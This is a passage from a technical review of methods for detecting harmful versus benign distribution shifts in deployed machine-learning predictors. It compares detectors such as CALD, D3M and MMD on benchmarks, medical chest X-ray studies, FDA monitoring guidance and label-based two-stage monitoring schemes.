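To separate such cases from harmful ones, they obtained true labels for the images that the classifier two-sample test most confidently assigned to deployment. They labeled between 0.1% and 1% of the images. Accuracy on these images can exaggerate the harm because they are the most unusual inputs. If 10% of all images are damaged and the predictor gets 50% of those and 95% of the others right, its overall accuracy is about 90%, but its accuracy on the labeled images may be 50%.

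Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on a real benign drift, using data on more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, with about 900 features per patient. They trained a model to predict death within 14 days on patients admitted before mid-2017, then monitored it on batches of 200 patients from each half-year from 2018 through 2021. The share of patients who died within 14 days varied between about 3.0% and 4.5%, but the model's performance barely fell. D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the other detectors did.

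A monitor that raises no alarm may just be too weak to detect anything. Another test therefore used a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died within 14 days, and gradually replaced the test patients with people over 85, of whom 7.8% died. The model's performance clearly fell, and D3M and every other method raised the alarm. The two results together are encouraging, but the harmful shift was extreme, so they don't show how D3M would respond to a moderate shift that matters to a hospital.

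The widest test of this kind evaluated CALD, the disagreement monitor for tabular foundation models. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues collected 14 shifts, seven in ordinary tables and seven in images or text that pretrained networks had converted into features. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, which gave seven harmful shifts and seven benign ones. Each batch contained 128 inputs. They ran CALD on two models, TabPFN and TabICL, and compared it with 15 other methods.

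The table averages the published rates for eight of the 17 results. "Correct silence" is the share of benign batches that raised no alarm. For a perfect detector of harm at the 5% level, it should be about 95%. The last column leaves out one benign dataset, Adult Income.

| Method | Harmful shifts detected | Correct silence, seven benign shifts | Correct silence without Adult Income |
|---|---|---|---|
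| CALD on TabICL | 95% | 57% | 50% |
| CALD on TabPFN | 77% | 47% | 38% |
| Highest class probability | 95% | 45% | 52% |
| KS on class probabilities | 88% | 47% | 55% |
| GradOrth (gradient directions) | 76% | 64% | 61% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 61% | 60% |
| MMD | 94% | 17% | 20% |
| H-divergence | 89% | 9% | 10% |

The two general tests at the bottom detected most harmful shifts, but they raised alarms almost all the time. MMD raised an alarm on every batch from five of the seven benign datasets. This is good evidence that input-only tests with enough data do not distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones.

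CALD on TabICL did much better, but so did the simplest baseline, which uses only the probability of the predicted class. The two detected harmful shifts equally often. CALD raised fewer alarms on benign shifts overall because of Adult Income, where accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift and the baseline always raised an alarm while CALD never did. On the other six benign datasets, the baseline raised slightly fewer alarms than CALD.

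On benign datasets, CALD on TabICL tended either to stay silent or to raise alarms throughout. It was correctly silent at least 76% of the time on four datasets and never on two others. The confidence baseline fell between these extremes on most of these datasets. CALD's pattern could be more useful to a hospital, since a steady false-alarm rate of 40% may be no better than constant alarms, but only if the engineers can find out beforehand which kind of dataset they have.

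Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues often quote the better of the two CALD results for each dataset. Choosing the better one every time would raise average correct silence to 68%, but engineers monitor one model and cannot choose after seeing the outcome. The two results can differ greatly. On the tissue images, CALD detected 19% of batches with TabPFN and all of them with TabICL. On the benign census data, Folktables, it was correctly silent 98% of the time with TabPFN and 42% with TabICL.

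Other experiments varied the strength of a shift directly and measured CALD's AUROC, which is 0.5 for a monitor no better than chance. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, AUROC rose steadily from 0.5 to 1.0 as accuracy fell. On artificial data, AUROC stayed near 0.5 when the inputs were shifted harmlessly by 0.7 standard deviations, but harmless shifts of 2.1 and 7.1 standard deviations triggered alarms. CALD therefore ignores small harmless shifts better than large ones, which is useful but is not the same as distinguishing harmful shifts from harmless ones.

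### Where the line between benign and harmful falls

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues derived the limit of 4.8 points from a standard bound on sampling error for 1,280 inputs, not from a judgment about how much accuracy loss is acceptable in an application. It is the smallest fall in accuracy that one can reliably confirm with a sample of that size, and four times as many inputs would halve it to 2.4 points.

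Four of the seven "benign" shifts lowered accuracy by between 2.8 and 4.5 points, so with that larger sample they would count as harmful. This would change the ranking, with MMD detecting 91% of the resulting 11 harmful shifts and CALD on TabICL detecting 78%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, CALD raised no alarm 97% of the time, and these results would count as missed alarms instead of correct ones.

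MMD would still raise too many alarms on the three remaining benign datasets, correctly raising none 22% of the time, against 62% for CALD. But the example shows how much the comparison depends on the fall in accuracy a user will accept. A bank that can accept a fall of 4 points would rank the same detectors differently from a hospital that cannot. Readers can apply their own limit when the detection rate and the fall in accuracy are published for each dataset.

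### Tuning on known shifts

In several of these experiments, the researchers had examples of the shift to be detected, which engineers installing a monitor do not have. For each known shift and batch size, Nguyen and colleagues searched for D3M settings that gave few false alarms and the highest detection rate. A team with only source data could tune for few false alarms but not for detection rate, so D3M's published detection rates are probably higher than a new user would get.

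CALD's main results have the same problem, because Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues tuned its learning rate on known shifts. With a fixed learning rate, average detection was similar, and the false-alarm rate on unshifted data was close to the theoretical limit.

Results on single datasets can still change when the average stays similar. In a separate analysis with TabPFN and a fixed learning rate of 0.001, the anchor losses that CALD compares were almost the same for shifted and unshifted data on CIFAR-10.1. But with the tuned learning rate, CALD on TabPFN detected every CIFAR-10.1 batch. The fixed version may still detect the shift, because a small difference can be enough if the losses vary little from batch to batch. Even so, the analysis suggests that a team should rely on the fixed-rate results for each dataset rather than on the main table.

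Most of the 15 baselines have little or nothing to tune, which also gives CALD an advantage. The baselines include neither the Detectron nor D3M, so the experiment does not show which disagreement method is best. Rahul Krishnan co-wrote the papers on all three methods, and Rabanser co-wrote the one on CALD. Researchers know how to get the best from their own method, so an outside group that gave every detector the same predictor and tuning effort might find smaller differences.

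### The same shifts with another predictor

The experiments on the Detectron and CALD have three shifts in common, which allows a rough comparison. In each cell, the first figure is the detection rate that Ginsberg and colleagues found with 50 inputs, and the second is the rate that Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues found with 128.

| Test | CIFAR-10.1 | Tissue images | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
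| KS on class probabilities | 12%, 89% | 87%, 94% | 46%, 81% |
| MMD | 5%, 68% | 69%, 100% | 27%, 100% |
| H-divergence | 4%, 50% | 23%, 100% | 37%, 100% |
| Disagreement (entropy Detectron, CALD on TabICL) | 92%, 99% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 71% |

The general tests improved a lot, most of all on CIFAR-10.1. The larger batches explain part of this. The predictor and its inputs also changed, because the second study passed the images through pretrained networks before any test or prediction. We can't tell from these figures how much each change contributed, but they do show that output-based tests don't always miss the shift to CIFAR-10.1.

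On the heart-disease data, the general tests detected shift more often than the disagreement test CALD, the reverse of the usual result. With 128 patients, MMD and the H-divergence detected every shifted batch, while CALD missed 29%. The classifier test detected 98% with only 50 patients. The data have few features and the shift is large, so a general test loses little power by checking for every kind of shift. A team with similar data would have reason to use a disagreement test only if it raised fewer false alarms, since general tests already detect the harmful shift.

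## Whether harmless shifts deserve an alarm

In the previous section's benchmarks, every alarm about a benign shift counted as a mistake. In practice, the harm from such an alarm depends on how people respond to it. An alarm that only adds a line to a log does almost no harm, but one that leads a hospital to withdraw a working model can do more damage than the shift.

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that benign shifts should be ignored because needless alarms cause delays and make a model much more expensive to deploy. If every alarm leads to retraining, the team pays for new labels, computing time and another round of validation, and may end up with a worse model. Dolin and colleagues warn that models that update themselves continually can fit random fluctuations and lose accuracy without anyone noticing. Frequent alarms also tire the people who receive them. Nguyen and colleagues link the choice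 of batch size to a user's tolerance for this "alert fatigue", since small batches give noisier results and may raise more alarms.

### A year of alarms

Suppose 100 shifts occur in a year, and 10 of them are harmful to the predictor. A general detector catches 95% of all shifts. A targeted detector catches 80% of the harmful shifts and raises an alarm for 10% of the harmless ones. The average results for the year are as follows.

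| | General detector | Targeted detector |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms about harmful shifts | 9.5 | 8 |
| Alarms about benign shifts | 85.5 | 9 |
| All alarms | 95 | 17 |
| Share of alarms that are about harmful shifts | 10% | 47% |
| Harmful shifts missed | 0.5 | 2 |

The general detector requires 78 more investigations and catches 1.5 more harmful shifts. It is therefore the better choice only if missing a harmful shift is more than 52 times as bad as having to investigate an alarm. A missed fall in the accuracy of a cancer screening tool could easily be that bad, while a few weeks of worse film recommendations might not be. The threshold is lower when harmful shifts are more common. It would be about 7 if 50 of the 100 shifts were harmful, and about 560 if only one was.

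This calculation assumes that staff investigate every alarm. If they investigate all of the targeted detector's alarms but ignore more than about 16% of the general detector's, they find fewer harmful shifts with the general detector.

However, the targeted detector in this example ignores benign shifts more reliably than CALD did in its benchmark. If the detector instead matched CALD's average rates on the TabICL model, flagging 95% of harmful shifts and 43% of benign ones, it would raise about 48 alarms in the year, and only one in five would be for a harmful shift.

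### Reasons to hear about harmless shifts

A broken sensor could cause shift A, in which x2 stays in the lower half of its range. The predictor f ignores x2, so its error stays at 10%, but the fault may get worse or affect other software that uses x2. Engineers can catch many of these faults with simple rules, such as a limit on missing values, but they have to anticipate a fault to write a rule for it.

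A shift that is harmless to today's predictor may also hurt its replacement. Suppose the engineers replace f with the slanted rule described earlier, whose boundary runs from x1 = 0.4 at the bottom of the square to 0.5 at the top. Its error is 5% on the old test data, half that of f, but 7.5% after shift A. Engineers who had ignored the shift would be testing the new model on out-of-date data.

Average error can hide harm to a small group. If one patient in ten belongs to a group whose error rises from 10% to 40%, overall error rises only from 10% to 13%, within a tolerance of 5 percentage points. This is a good reason to set a separate tolerance for each important group. It is a weaker reason to report every change in the inputs, because a general test may also miss a change in a small group.

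Finally, a change in the population can come before a change in the relation between input and label. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of immigration to a city. New residents may bring diseases that a chest X-ray classifier was not trained to recognize, and the classifier may label their X-rays as normal.

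Most of these reasons call for a record that engineers read before they repair, retrain or replace something. They rarely justify interrupting a doctor.

### Chest X-rays during the pandemic

Kore and colleagues asked whether a hospital that tracks only its model's performance would notice a change in its patients. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The model scored each image for 14 findings. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that an image with a given finding scores higher than an image without it, averaged over the findings.

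MMD tests on the model's outputs, combined with features from a separate image network, each compared 500 images from one period with 500 from an earlier one. The model's AUROC barely changed during the first wave of COVID-19, but the tests detected both the arrival of the disease and the end of the wave, with some delay. Radiologists could see the change clearly in the images.

This shows that inputs can change while performance stays stable, but not that the change was harmless. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUROC did not measure whether the model helped doctors recognise it. A language program also extracted the "true" labels from radiologists' reports, and such a program can make more mistakes when the patient population changes. The repeated tests were not corrected for multiple testing, so the study doesn't show how many false alarms a hospital would get over several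 years.

In simulated shifts, Kore and colleagues compared samples of 4,000 images and replaced part of the new sample with patients from one group. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. They could not explain the difference, and warned that such tests may not protect all groups of patients equally. With 4,000 images, the test detected an increase in men only when it reached 40%, and with 500 images it never did. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 chest X-rays.

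Average performance was also a poor guide to performance on individual findings. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the average scores changed by less than 3%, while the scores for individual findings were more sensitive to the change. Tracking every finding separately would reveal more, but they found the results very noisy and hard for staff to follow.

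Kore and colleagues make a stronger case for general alarms with an example in which the hospital has labels. A triage tool may give false alerts in at most 10% of cases. Every month, staff check 90 men and 10 women, which matches the ratio among the hospital's patients at the time. They find 7 false alerts among the men and 2 among the women, or 9% overall. If the hospital's patients later become 90% female but staff keep checking the same mix, their estimate stays at 9% while the true rate rises to about 19%. (The paper gives 9.8% and 23%, which do not match its counts.) An alarm about the inputs would prompt staff to change the sample. A random sample of current patients would also solve the problem.

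Kore and colleagues accept that a hospital with prompt and perfect labels doesn't need drift detection for safety, although detection could still help explain a fall in performance. The case for general alarms is therefore strongest where labels are late or come from an outdated sample or another program.

### Different alarms for different problems

An alarm about a benign shift does more harm if staff mistake it for evidence of a failing model. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, built a test case in which this interpretation was certain to be wrong. They used two public chest X-ray classifiers whose last layer turns 1,024 internal features h into outputs Wh + b, where W is a matrix and b a list of constants. If a change δ in the features satisfies Wδ = 0, then

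W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b,

and no output changes. They added changes of this kind, in three sizes, to the features of 2,000 images in each classifier. An MMD test on the features raised an alarm in all six cases, and the same kind of test on five of the outputs raised none.

They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or darkening them. The test on the features detected 97% of these changes and the test on the outputs detected 52%. Typically, about 87% of the change in the features (measured by squared distance) was in directions that could not affect the five outputs.

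Badea and colleagues also tested which signals predicted the damage. For the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and true labels, the best signal was the change in the average output probabilities. Its prediction error was less than half that of a baseline that always guessed the average damage seen in other kinds of alteration. The feature-based signals did no better than the baseline. For AUROC, however, the best feature-based signal had an error 43% below the baseline, while the output-based signal's error was 63% above it. A detector suited to one kind of harm may therefore predict another poorly, and whether a shift counts as "benign" depends on the measure chosen.

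These changes were artificial, and both classifiers fell short of the minimum quality set in advance. Two other networks met a somewhat lower minimum and gave the same result for changes that cannot affect the outputs.

Badea and colleagues recommend a different response to each kind of alarm. An alarm about the features is a reason to check the scanners, the image processing and the source of the data. An alarm from a harm detector may justify human review, recalibration or a return to an earlier version of the model. This would send most alarms about benign shifts to engineers, who can fix the causes, rather than to clinicians.

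### Proposals and guidance for medical monitoring

Dolin and colleagues want statistical monitoring to become standard for predictive AI in healthcare. They argue that clinicians now check performance by hand and only occasionally, so patients may come to harm before anyone notices a decline. Formal tests have known error rates and reproducible results, which matters to regulators.

As described earlier, their scheme tests performance only after a test has found a change in the data. If performance has fallen too far, a third step looks for the group of patients with the largest fall:

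maximise (performance in group G before deployment − performance in group G now), with at least r patients in G.

The hospital can then collect more labels from that group and recalibrate the model for it. Dolin and colleagues also suggest testing whether the joint distribution of the inputs and the correctness of each prediction has changed. This test can detect that errors have moved from one group to another even when the average error rate is the same.

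An alarm about a benign shift is tolerable in this scheme because it leads only to another test. But each added test is another chance to miss a harmful shift. If the first two tests each have 80% power and their results are independent, both will detect only 64% of harmful shifts. The first stage needs labels to detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Searching many groups will also often turn up a bad result by chance. With 20 separate groups of 50 patients and a true error rate of 10% in each, there is a 39% chance that at least one group shows an error rate of 20% or more. Dolin and colleagues list the search for affected groups and the shortage of labels among the open problems.

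In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes its advice that manufacturers should generally have a plan to monitor performance after a device goes on sale. According to the law firm Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, such plans would cover changes in performance and possible causes, such as shifts in the input data. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026 and that the agency had made finishing it a priority for the following 12 months.

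Much remained open in 2025, when the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* asked manufacturers, hospitals and others how they detect changes in inputs and outputs, what triggers a closer evaluation, and how they define and respond to a decline in performance. The agency stressed that the document was not guidance. It also observed that retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks, the main evidence for many devices, are not designed to predict behaviour in changing clinical conditions.

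Another FDA document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), may make it easier to act on an alarm. It is final guidance on plans for future updates to AI devices. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a manufacturer with such a plan can make the updates it covers without a new application for each one. A needless update still takes work, but it need not cause a regulatory delay if the plan covers it.

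More practical advice may come from ECRI, a nonprofit that works on healthcare safety. ECRI (2026) announced on December 3 that it had won an FDA contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to help develop the evaluation framework. ECRI advises hospitals that buy such devices to agree on how to spot failures and who has the authority to switch a device off. Agreeing on who has authority matters for benign shifts too, because a hospital that has not decided who responds to an alarm is more likely to ignore it or overreact.

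### Labelling inputs only after an alarm

A compromise is to let a general detector raise the first alarm and then use a few labels to decide whether the shift is harmful. Rabanser and colleagues do this with the classifier two-sample test:

1. Run the test, which trains a domain classifier to tell source inputs from deployed ones.
2. If it raises an alarm, rank the deployed inputs by the domain classifier's confidence that they come from deployment.
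3. Obtain true labels for the highest-ranked inputs and measure f's accuracy on them.
4. Treat the shift as harmful if this accuracy is too far below f's accuracy on source data. The user decides how far is too far.

Rabanser and colleagues report that labels for 0.1% to 1% of the inputs are enough, or 10 to 100 in a batch of 10,000. The procedure correctly identified a harmful shift when they rotated, moved and enlarged handwritten digits. It classified the shift as harmless in COIL-100, the photographs of 100 objects described earlier, and they concluded that the classifier was safe to use on the new angles.

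A very small number of labels can give only a rough estimate of accuracy. COIL-100 provided 2,400 deployed images, so labeling 1% of them gives 24 labels. If a classifier is right about 90% of the time, the estimate from those labels has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is too large to check a tolerance of 5 points.

More labels would not remove the bias that comes from choosing extreme examples. Under shift B, an ideal domain classifier ranks the inputs between 0.4 and 0.5 highest, because only their share has grown. The predictor f is wrong on all of them, so its measured error is 100%, although its true error is 20%. With a tolerance of 15 points, the engineers would wrongly call this shift harmful.

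The bias can also make a harmful shift look harmless. Suppose the share of inputs with x1 above 0.9 triples to 30%, while the share between 0.4 and 0.5 doubles to 20%. The highest-ranked inputs now all lie above 0.9, where f is always right. The procedure would classify the shift as harmless even though f's error has doubled.

Engineers can correct the bias by labelling some inputs at every level of the ranking and weighting each level by its share of the batch. Under shift B, the top level holds 20% of the inputs and f is wrong on all of them, while f is right on the other 80%. The weighted error is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 0% = 20%, which is the true error rate. A simple random sample also works but usually needs more labels for the same precision.

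A two-stage monitor could reduce labelling in the hypothetical year. Suppose the team tests one batch a day, each of the 100 shifts affects a single day, and the team labels 50 random inputs after every alarm from the general detector. The detector raises 95 alarms on days with a shift and, at the 5% level, about 13 on the other 265 days. The team then labels about 5,400 inputs, compared with 18,250 if it labelled 50 every day.

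Suppose also that f's error is normally 10%, that harmful shifts raise it to 25%, and that the team reports a problem if it finds at least 9 errors among the 50 labels. The team would reach that threshold about 91% of the time after a harmful shift and 6% of the time otherwise. Each year, staff would receive about 14 reports, about 60% of them for harmful shifts, and would miss between one and two harmful shifts. This procedure is better than the targeted detector in every respect except that it needs labels.

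Daily labelling would miss slightly fewer harmful shifts but produce about 21 false reports instead of 6. It would also detect concept shifts that leave the inputs unchanged, for which the two-stage monitor would request labels only by chance. The team could detect these shifts by also labelling ten random inputs on each day without an alarm, which would require about 2,600 more labels a year. A single test needs about 20 labels to detect a lasting change like shift C, so the team would then find such a change within a few days.
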